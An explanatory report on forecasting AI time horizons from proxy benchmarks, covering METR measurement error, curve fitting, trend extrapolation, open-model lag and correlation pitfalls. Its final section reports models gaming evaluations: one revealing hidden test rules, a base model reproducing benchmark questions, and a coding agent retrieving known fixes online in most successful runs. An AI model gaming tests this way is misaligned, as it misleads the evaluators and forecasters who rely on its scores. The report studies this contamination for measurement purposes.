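The largest overestimate in the table is the AECI forecast of a 5.5-hour 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, against METR's 3 hours 6 minutes. According to the sequel, METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI score was for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. A similar gap in software engineering seems plausible, but METR had not published a result for the launch version that could show whether there was one.

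The same uncertainty applies to Donahue's forecast of 2.7 hours, which looks accurate. Donahue also used scores from the launch version, so if that version has an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, the forecast was only about half the true value. A measurement of the early version can't show which of the two forecasts was better.

The 50% forecasts for Mythos Preview have a different problem. The longest task in METR's suite takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. If a model still succeeds on about half of the longest tasks, little data beyond that point constrains the success curve, so the 50% horizon depends on the curve's assumed shape and on results from much shorter tasks.

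METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6. It changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had actually failed some of them. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length, so the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Epoch AI lists 17 hours 25 minutes as the best METR horizon, presumably the point estimate for the early Mythos Preview. If that model's curve had been as flat as Opus 4.6's, its measured 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would have implied a 50% horizon of 32 hours. The AECI forecast of 40.3 hours was therefore impossible to check, as its author had warned.

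The 80% horizon stays within the range of the tasks, so forecasters can still compare it with a prediction. But the 80% horizon is a less independent check than it appears, because METR fits only two numbers per model, the position and the steepness of the curve. METR notes that a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon as a result. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. A link fitted to METR's 80% figures can still predict the next 80% figure if METR keeps using the same curve.

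Changing the task suite can move the same model's time horizon by 50% or more, so results on the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 won't be a clean test of the older forecasts.

### Why an R² above 0.99 was not enough

The AECI fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99, and Donahue's had an R² of 0.977. Their forecasts for Mythos Preview were 40 and 16 hours, a factor of 2.5 apart, so at least one forecast was poor despite the close fit.

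The wide range of the calibration sets helps explain the high R². Donahue's list of METR results has eight Claude models, from Claude 3 Opus at 4 minutes to Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and their horizons have a standard deviation of about 2.5 doublings. If a line through these eight had an R² of exactly 0.99, the residual error would be 0.27 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.2.

The forecast of 40.3 hours is far from the centre of the eight fitted points, so its leverage is high, about 0.82, which raises the standard error to 0.36 of a doubling. Eight points and two fitted constants leave six degrees of freedom, so the 95% prediction interval extends 2.45 standard errors each way. This is a factor of 1.8, giving a range of 22 to 74 hours. The range still assumes that the index score is exact, the line stays straight and METR tests the same version of the model.

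Donahue's results show how much the straight-line assumption matters. All three fits in the table use the same 19 models, and the typical error comes from predicting each model from the other 18.

| Shape of the link | R² | Typical error on the omitted model | Forecast for Mythos Preview (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 |
| Cubic | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 |

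R² can only rise as the curve becomes more flexible, so the cubic has the highest. The cubic also turns downwards beyond the data and predicts a shorter horizon for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6, a weaker model. When fitted to the 14 newer models, the line and the quadratic both predict about 16 hours, which is somewhat reassuring. But their predictions for the 80% horizon differ, at 2.7 and 1.4 hours, and the quadratic's is much further from METR's result.

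For those 14 models, the straight line's median leave-one-out error was only 9%, but most of the omitted models are in the middle of the range. At the top, the line gives about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, 25% less than METR measured. Donahue's headline result, a 33% increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, compares the measured horizon for Opus 4.6 with the predicted one for Mythos Preview. If both horizons are predicted from the line, the increase is about 80%.

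Single benchmarks were worse predictors. Donahue predicted the horizon of Mythos Preview from each of six benchmarks separately and got estimates from 5.4 to 18.1 hours, with leave-one-out errors of 28% to 73%. Mythos Preview scored higher on all six benchmarks than any model in the calibration set.

A residual error of a factor of 1.2 is also suspiciously small. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 33 to 107 minutes, which implies a standard error of a factor of 1.35. Independent measurement errors of that size would scatter the points more widely around the line, except by luck. Much of the error is probably common to all of METR's horizons and so adds no scatter.

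### How far METR's own errors limit the verdict

Seven forecasts in the table can be compared with an interval, and only one falls outside it. Epoch AI forecast 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, just below the interval's lower end of 2.7 hours. Falling inside the interval is a weak test, since the one for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. In January 2026, a METR researcher admitted to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Epoch AI's forecast was too short by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

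METR's intervals roughly indicate how much of the forecast error could come from measurement error. For Epoch AI's three models, they imply an average measurement error variance equal to 46% of the average squared forecast error. That probably overstates the contribution of measurement error, because errors common to all the models are also in the calibration data and so don't add to the forecast error. The wrong ranking is harder to attribute to measurement error, since errors shared by all three models can't change their order.

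The result for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on how METR analyses the data:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

The poll's prediction of 7.9 hours was a third too low by the first analysis and 10% too high by the second. The analyses differ mainly because of a few optimisation tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, so the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

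The correction for task length addresses overestimated lengths among the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. A task can therefore be among the longest partly because its length was overestimated, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. To estimate this bias, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR considers the result very uncertain.

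ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the percentage increase were similar for every model, it would raise the calibration set and the new result together, so the refitted link would include it. METR found that errors in task length had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting those errors would mainly lower the top of the line, which forecasts for new models rely on most.

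METR needs more tasks to reduce this uncertainty, because running the models more often on the same tasks would not remove much of it. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs of a model on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so an extra run adds little information.

Nguyen and Fithian also replaced METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. This changed the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where difficulty hardly increases with human time, and moved some estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the flat region can't explain the missed predictions since December 2025. It could, however, change the slope of a link that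 relies on models from the time of GPT-4.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also suggests why a linear link works so well. They give each model an ability score based on its results across METR's whole suite. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than for their own horizon estimates. METR's horizon is thus very nearly an ability score expressed in minutes. The ECI is also an ability score, so linking the two mostly means relating one measure of ability to another.

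This is fine for predicting METR's next published number. Predicting how long a task a model can really complete also requires knowing how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and METR's data on this relationship stop at 30 hours. A forecast of 40 hours assumes that the relationship stays roughly straight for longer tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect.

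## Projecting the proxy into the future

To forecast the time horizon of a future model, a forecaster first has to estimate the model's proxy score. The forecaster can extend the proxy's past trend to the target date, predict the proxy from an input such as training compute, or predict it from a related series that moves earlier.

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) notes that if American spending on research and development had kept growing as it did in the mid-1960s, it would have exceeded gross national product long before 2000.

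### Two steps against one

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran the most direct test of whether a projected proxy helps. They compared ways to predict how the best models of the day would score on six benchmarks. Two one-step methods fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Four two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The general measure was either the first principal component of the other benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

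For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Input | No proxy | Through Elo rating | Through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
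| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method predicted the principal component from release date, then scores from the principal component. It had 34% less error than predicting scores directly from the date and 31% less than the better one-step method. The least accurate method also had two steps, predicting the Elo rating from compute and then scores from the Elo rating. Its error was 19.7 points, far more than the error from using compute alone. The first-step linear fits all had an R² of at least 0.91, so a close fit to past data did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

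As with straight-line links, a proxy projected from the date alone adds no information by itself, because putting a proxy that changes linearly with time into an S-shaped curve gives another S-shaped curve in time. The improvement therefore has to come from the data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the one-step curve only to the few models that were the best of their time. In the two-step method, they used those models for the trend in capability but all available models for the link, which brought in evidence that the direct forecast had left out.

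The test is small. It counts errors only for the record-setting models in each group, and some test periods last just two months. The difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could easily be noise, and the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo rating from release date and then benchmark performance from Elo rating, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They made a low forecast for models running in a simple agent program and a high forecast based on the best published results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified in their simple program and 62% in the best public one.

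For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues made a low forecast of 54% and a high forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had by then reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the high forecast was about six points too high. The low forecast was more than 16 points too low, since leading models were scoring above 70% even in a minimal agent program that gave them only a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they made no allowance for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On this benchmark, only the low forecast was too conservative. Simple agent programs had largely caught up with elaborate ones, probably because developers now train models to work as agents.

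They also forecast scores of 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where 1 is the expert baseline. Their central estimate for reaching that baseline was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Forecasting from training compute

Computing power was once the usual input for such forecasts. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested it on models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The method begins with a scaling law for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

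loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants from earlier training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Many combinations of N and D give the same loss, so the forecaster finds the one that takes the fewest operations and calls that number of operations the model's scaled compute. The forecaster then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from scaled compute.

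Epoch AI held out the largest models and predicted their overall scores across one further order of magnitude of compute, with an average error of 6 percentage points. The error grew as the predictions extended across more compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks; more than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger ones. The method also needs models that have already made some progress on the benchmark, because it is hard to tell where the steep part of the curve begins if every score is near the bottom.

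Later work showed that the relation between compute and capability changes from year to year, which is a bigger problem. Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Llama models that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units to capability on their scale. Better algorithms add another 0.30 units a year without extra compute. The capability of the best models has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so slightly more than half of the increase would come from algorithms. The rest corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

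A forecaster who fits capability to compute and applies the result to models released a year later therefore underestimates their capability by about 0.30 units. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, this makes the forecast time horizon too short by a factor of three. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or a factor of 1.4 to 6.3.

The release date captures both kinds of progress, which may be why it did better than compute in Pimpale and colleagues' two-step tests. Release dates are also public, whereas developers now rarely disclose training compute. The compute figures in those tests count only the initial training on text, not the later reinforcement learning or the extra computing that reasoning models use when they answer.

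But compute has one advantage over the date, because a forecaster may know beforehand that compute growth will change. Suppose compute doubles each year instead of growing 4.5-fold, while algorithms improve as before. Capability then rises by 0.41 units a year, and after three years the horizon is about 4.5 times shorter than the date trend implies. A forecaster who uses only dates would not notice the slowdown until new models fell below the trend line.

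### From the index to a time horizon in 2028

Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index to October 2028. At 0.55 units a year, capability would reach about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The paper's formula gives a central figure of about 11 calendar weeks, rather than the published 17. A capability of 4.4 corresponds to exp(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58), or about 115,000 minutes. That is 1,920 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A figure of 17 calendar weeks would require a capability of about 4.5, so the two published figures may come from slightly different projections.

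The ends of the interval show that Ho and colleagues used calendar weeks. The limits of their interval for the trend are 0.45 and 0.67 units a year. Adding three years of growth at those rates to GPT-5's 2.65 gives capabilities of 4.00 and 4.66, which the formula converts into 440 and 5,020 hours, or 2.6 and 30 calendar weeks. But a time horizon counts the hours a person spends on the task, and people don't work around the clock. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval runs from 11 to 125, and a capability of 4.4 corresponds to nearly a year of full-time work.

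The next table shows how the interval widens, starting from GPT-5's capability in October 2025. The central figure for 2028 is lower than 1,920 hours because exactly three years of growth brings capability to 4.3. The last column adds an error for converting the index to a horizon, using the typical factor of 1.64 from Epoch AI's three forecasts of December 2025.

| Date | Lower (hours) | Central (hours) | Upper (hours) | Upper ÷ lower | Upper ÷ lower with conversion error |
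|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 16 | 23 | 36 | 2.3 | 8 |
| October 2027 | 84 | 175 | 424 | 5.1 | 13 |
| October 2028 | 440 | 1,330 | 5,020 | 11 | 23 |

One year ahead, most of the uncertainty comes from converting the proxy into the target capability. By the third year, uncertainty about the trend matters more, because an error in the slope grows with every year of the projection and the formula then puts it in an exponent. The published interval includes only the uncertainty in the slope, so by this measure it is about half as wide as it should be.

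It is also unclear what a horizon of 48 working weeks would mean. Cotra points out that a team can split a month-long software project into parts but can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job. A year-long project may therefore be more like a collection of shorter tasks. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and a projection to 1,920 hours would add little. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

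### When the trend speeds up

All of these projections assume a constant rate of progress. In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI compared two ways of fitting the record scores on the ECI: a single straight line and two connected lines. The best two-line fit put the change in April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines always fit more closely than one, so Epoch AI also used a criterion that penalises the extra parameters. Two lines still scored better than one on this criterion in 90% of resampled data sets.

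Ho and colleagues found an acceleration at about the same time on their own scale, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. They treat a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average.

If the change is real, a single line through the whole period averages a slow phase and a fast one. Its slope of 0.55 is too low for recent models, and even the upper limit of 0.67 is below the recent rate of 0.69. Three more years at the recent rate would give a horizon of about 6,200 hours, which is more than four times the central figure in the table and above the published interval. The interval covers uncertainty about where the line lies, but not the possibility that the trend isn't a single straight line.

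Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using scores up to August 2026. The record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. By the end of February 2025, less than six months after the release of the first reasoning models, the two lines were 8 points apart. At the illustrative slope of 0.2 doublings per point, a forecaster who had stayed on the older, non-reasoning line would have predicted a horizon too short by a factor of about three.

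The faster rate, 15.5 points a year, stayed accurate in the first half of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1 in November 2025. From there, the faster rate projects 161.7 for 9 June 2026, and the slower rate of 8.3 projects 157.7. Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5 that day.

The reasoning-model line gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. That interval alone corresponds to a 3.9-fold range in the time horizon. The forecast is for a model that sets a record on that day, so it tends to be higher than the existing record. On 13 August, for example, the line had reached 164.5, but no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's 162.5 since June.

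### A direct forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's January forecast extrapolated time horizons directly, without an index. The longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up.

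In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours by the end of the year would have taken only one more doubling in almost 11 months. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. That would take about three doublings, or one every three and a half months. Cotra also cited the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours in METR's suite.

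The index would have led to a similar forecast in January. Ho and colleagues' line gives roughly 35 hours for the end of 2026, which is within Cotra's original range of 15 to 40. Using only the faster rate since 2024 gives about 65 hours. The choice of years to fit therefore affected the forecast more than the choice between a direct and an indirect method.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour horizon is much closer to the January median than to the March guess. But Cotra was forecasting horizons on tasks like those in the old suite, and changing the tasks can change a model's horizon considerably, so this result isn't enough to show which forecast was better.

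Forecasters can at least check whether their trends agree. The National Materials Advisory Board recommended projecting several related measures separately, testing the results against the known relationship between them, and adjusting any that conflict, using what the forecaster knows about which measures depend on which. If the index keeps rising by 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues' formula implies that horizons will double every 4.1 months. In the trend Cotra started from, they double every six months or slightly more. The two trends can't both continue unless the formula changes, so a forecaster who relied on either one in January had a reason to widen the interval.

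### Series that move first

Some forecasts avoid extrapolation altogether. If one technology reliably follows another, the leader's past shows the follower's future. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, calls the leading technology a precursor. The standard example was aircraft speed, since combat aircraft reached each new speed years before transport aircraft did. With a lag of L years, the forecast is

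follower's level at time t = precursor's level at time t − L

This works up to L years ahead. Beyond that, the forecaster has to extrapolate the precursor too.

As Hetman explains, the lag is hard to measure. The two series rarely contain machines with exactly the same performance, so the forecaster has to interpolate between them. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter entered service in 1944 with a top speed of about 540 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which cruised at a similar speed, began carrying passengers in 1958, which suggests a lag of 14 years. The American F-104, a fighter capable of twice the speed of sound, also entered service in 1958. With the same lag, an airliner of that speed would have entered service in 1972.

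Concorde began commercial flights in 1976, so the forecast would have been only four years early, but it would have failed as a guide to what came next. Boeing's planned airliner, designed for 2.7 times the speed of sound, lost its government funding in 1971. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and airliners since then have stayed below the speed of sound. Military aircraft still showed what was technically possible, but airlines had to pay for the fuel and couldn't subject people on the ground to sonic booms. Hetman considered the method justified only if there is good evidence that one technology leads to the other or that both have a common cause. Combat and transport aircraft had a common cause in better engines and aerodynamics, but that didn't keep their speeds rising together once cost began to limit only transport aircraft.

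### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight and closed AI models form a similar pair of series. Anyone can download open-weight models, while closed models are available only through their developers' services. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so today's closed models indicate what people will soon be able to download and modify. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the lag at six to seven months.

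The table shows how much the lag can vary, using four older open models that set records for open models on the ECI in 2025. The first lag is the number of months since a closed model first reached at least the same score in Epoch AI's data. The second is the number of months since the trend line for record-setting reasoning models passed that score. The third is the number of months since a closed model first reached at least the same METR time horizon, using data collected by Epoch AI.

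| Open model | Release | Lag by first closed match (months) | Lag by trend line (months) | Lag in time horizon (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 | 4.1 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Over ten months, the lag ranged from one month to nearly seven. The two ways of measuring it on the index differ by up to a month because closed models are released at irregular intervals. Errors in the scores matter more, since the 90% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking is 3.8 points wide, or more than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

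The lag was also longer in time horizon than on the index for two of the three models with both figures. Kimi K2 Thinking matched the index score of a closed model released less than seven months earlier, but its 54-minute horizon was similar to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. METR's interval for Kimi runs from 25 to 98 minutes, so the difference between the two lags could be noise. If it is real, a forecaster who takes the lag from the index will expect open models to manage long tasks sooner than they actually will.

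An error in the lag carries over into the forecast at the rate at which the precursor is improving:

error in the forecast score = precursor's rate of progress × error in the lag

If the score rises 14 points a year, each month of error in the lag changes the forecast score by 1.2 points and the forecast horizon by about 18%. A forecaster who assumes a lag of three months when the true lag is six and a half will predict a score 4 points too high and a horizon 1.8 times as long as it should be. The same mistake makes predicted dates too early. If a closed model released in December 2026 has a new ability to attack computer systems, a forecaster using the three-month lag would expect an open model to match it in March 2027. Using the cybersecurity lag of six and a half months, the forecaster would expect it in June or July.

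A lag forecast has an advantage when progress speeds up, because it uses the closed models' actual scores, which already include any acceleration so far. But this works only if open models stay the same number of months behind. If they instead stay the same number of points behind, the lag in months shrinks as progress speeds up. A gap of 4 points is nearly six months at the pre-2024 rate of 8.3 points a year, but about three months at 15.5 points a year.

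## Why a correlation that held stops holding

A lag forecast and a fitted link both assume that two quantities will keep moving together as they did in the past. That assumption can fail even when the past correlation was close to 1, but a forecaster who knows how it fails can often test for the problem in advance.

### Two series that both rise

Any two quantities that grow steadily correlate strongly over time, even if they are unrelated. The table gives made-up figures for the record score on a benchmark and the number of electric-car chargers in a town.

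| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record score | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 25 |
| Change in score | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Chargers | 20 | 27 | 34 | 37 | 40 | 45 |
| Change in chargers | – | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The score and the number of chargers have a correlation of 0.98. A standard significance test would put the chance of such a strong correlation between unrelated quantities below one in a thousand. But the test is valid only if the six years are independent, and they aren't, because each year starts from where the last one ended.

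The yearly changes have a correlation of exactly zero. In the two years when the score rose by 4 points, the town added seven chargers in one year and three in the other, and it did the same in the two years when the score rose by 2. A link fitted to the levels would work well until one of the trends changed. If the score stopped rising, the link would predict no new chargers.

Testing changes instead of levels adds noise, because each change contains the errors of two measurements. Suppose the true change in time horizon from one model to the next has a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the error in each measured horizon has the same standard deviation. The measured changes then have a variance of 0.75, of which only 0.25 comes from the true changes, so their reliability is one third. Even a perfect proxy would correlate with them at only √(1/3), or 0.58. A weak correlation between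 changes may therefore just reflect noise, though a strong one is good evidence of a real connection. Comparing models released at about the same time also removes most of the trend, with only one measurement error per model.

A shared trend can distort a real relationship too. More training compute makes models more capable, but developers were also improving their algorithms while compute was growing. Ho and colleagues based their estimate of 0.39 units of capability for ten times more compute on families of Llama models, each built with a single training recipe. When they fitted all models with known compute instead, the estimate rose to 0.51, because that estimate also included some of the progress that came from algorithms. A forecaster who used 0.51 for a model with ten times the compute and unchanged algorithms would predict a time horizon about 1.6 times too long. The size of the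 bias is uncertain, since one of the three Llama families gave 0.46 on its own.

### A narrower range of systems

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the target over all AI models, so it accounts for 81% of the target's variance and leaves 19%. Among the leading models, the proxy's spread might be only a quarter as wide. The variance it accounts for then shrinks to a sixteenth, from 0.81 to 0.051, while the 0.19 stays as it was. The proxy now accounts for 0.051 out of 0.241, or 21%, and the correlation is 0.46. In general, if u is the narrow spread divided by the full one,

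narrow correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

The difference matters most for rankings. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the model with the higher proxy value also has the higher target value in 86% of pairs drawn from the full range. Among the leading models, this falls to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A benchmark narrows the range in the same way when every leading model scores near the maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this saturation among the main problems with public benchmarks.

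Forecasts of the harder capability from the easier one are no worse than before. To check this for real models, a forecaster should compare the residual error for the leading models with that for the calibration set. The two should be about the same. The correlation is a poor check because estimates of it from small groups are so uncertain. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.46, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8.

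The formula assumes that the data follow a straight line with equal scatter along it and that the proxy determines which systems are in the narrow group. If METR measured only models it already expected to have long horizons, for example, selection would depend partly on the target, and the line fitted to those models would usually be too flat.

### Chains of proxies

Forecasters sometimes join two correlations. If a quick test A correlates with a benchmark B, and B correlates with the target C, it is tempting to use A to predict C. But the two correlations only limit the third to a range:

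r_AC = r_AB × r_BC ± √[(1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_BC²)]

The formula is easier to understand if each correlation is treated as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6°. If A and C are each 45.6° from B, on opposite sides, they are about 91° apart, so their correlation is just below zero.

| Correlation of each link | Lowest possible correlation of A and C | Correlation if A and C are related only through B | Highest possible |
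|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The lowest value can occur when B is the total of two unrelated parts. If a benchmark is half mathematics and half writing, a mathematics test may correlate well with the total but not predict how well a model writes.

In a chain of strong correlations, the first and last quantities can be much less strongly correlated. With three correlations of 0.95 in a row, the correlation between the first and last quantities could be as low as 0.58. Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their short adaptability test and SWE-bench. If SWE-bench correlated with time horizons at 0.8, the correlation between the short test and time horizons could be from 0.57 to 0.95.

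These limits hold only if all the correlations come from the same systems. If one study covers small open models and another covers the leading closed ones, the true correlation between A and C could be even lower. To address this, the forecaster can measure A and C together on at least some systems and use the results as a calibration set.

### Scores that people try to raise

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern generalised this into what is now called Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, where developers can weaken the correlation between score and capability by training on the test items or tuning models to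 please the raters.

Some of the disappointment with high scores has a more innocent cause. Suppose ten leading models have true index values with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each score has an error of 2 points. The reliability of the scores is then 2.5² / (2.5² + 2²), or 0.61, and the best estimate of a model's true value is

group average + 0.61 × (score − group average)

The highest of the ten scores will typically be 4.9 points above the average, with 3.0 of those points real and 1.9 due to luck. At the illustrative slope of 0.2 doublings per point, the luck makes the predicted time horizon 1.3 times too long, even if nobody has gamed the test. On a fresh set of questions, the top model would score closer to the average, but it would still be the most likely of the ten to be the best.

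The same bias affects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models* measures the gap between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. The first model to pass has often had a lucky result, and benchmarks usually test more closed models, so closed models have more chances to get one early.

Training or tuning a model for the test can raise its score without improving the capability, so the correlation no longer holds for that model. Choosing the top scorer from a larger group still brings some gain in true capability on average, whereas more tuning may bring none.

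*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study, measured how much models' scores drop when existing coding tasks are changed. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code, with new solutions and tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder, but measuring how much would require testing a model that had never seen the originals.

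Other results from the study are harder to explain innocently. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found hidden test rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

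The researchers also tested four base models, which have been through initial training on text but not later tuning. After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test set and their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of those in GSM8K. Marking every reproduced question as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points.

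That adjustment underestimates ERNIE's capability, since the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The published figures imply that it solved all the remaining HumanEval problems and about 86% of the remaining GSM8K problems, compared with 91% of the full GSM8K set. These scores may still be inflated, because the matching rule required an exact copy and would have missed questions that ERNIE had memorised less perfectly. The true effect of the leak is probably somewhere between these two calculations.

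Agents can also find answers during the test. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Both benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access can look for the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access.

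As with selective reporting, inflated scores mislead a forecaster only if the inflation grows over time or varies between developers. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell by 0.89 in log-odds on the changed tasks, which is roughly 4 to 6 ECI points at the rates for the two mathematics tests used earlier to explain the index. If all its scores were inflated by that much and the calibration models' scores were accurate, its predicted time horizon would be about twice as long as it should be.

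One check is to compare public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The four-month difference equals nearly 5 ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year, so a forecaster who relied on public tests would overestimate open models. Part of the difference may instead come from how the models are tested. Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty installations there can lower the scores.

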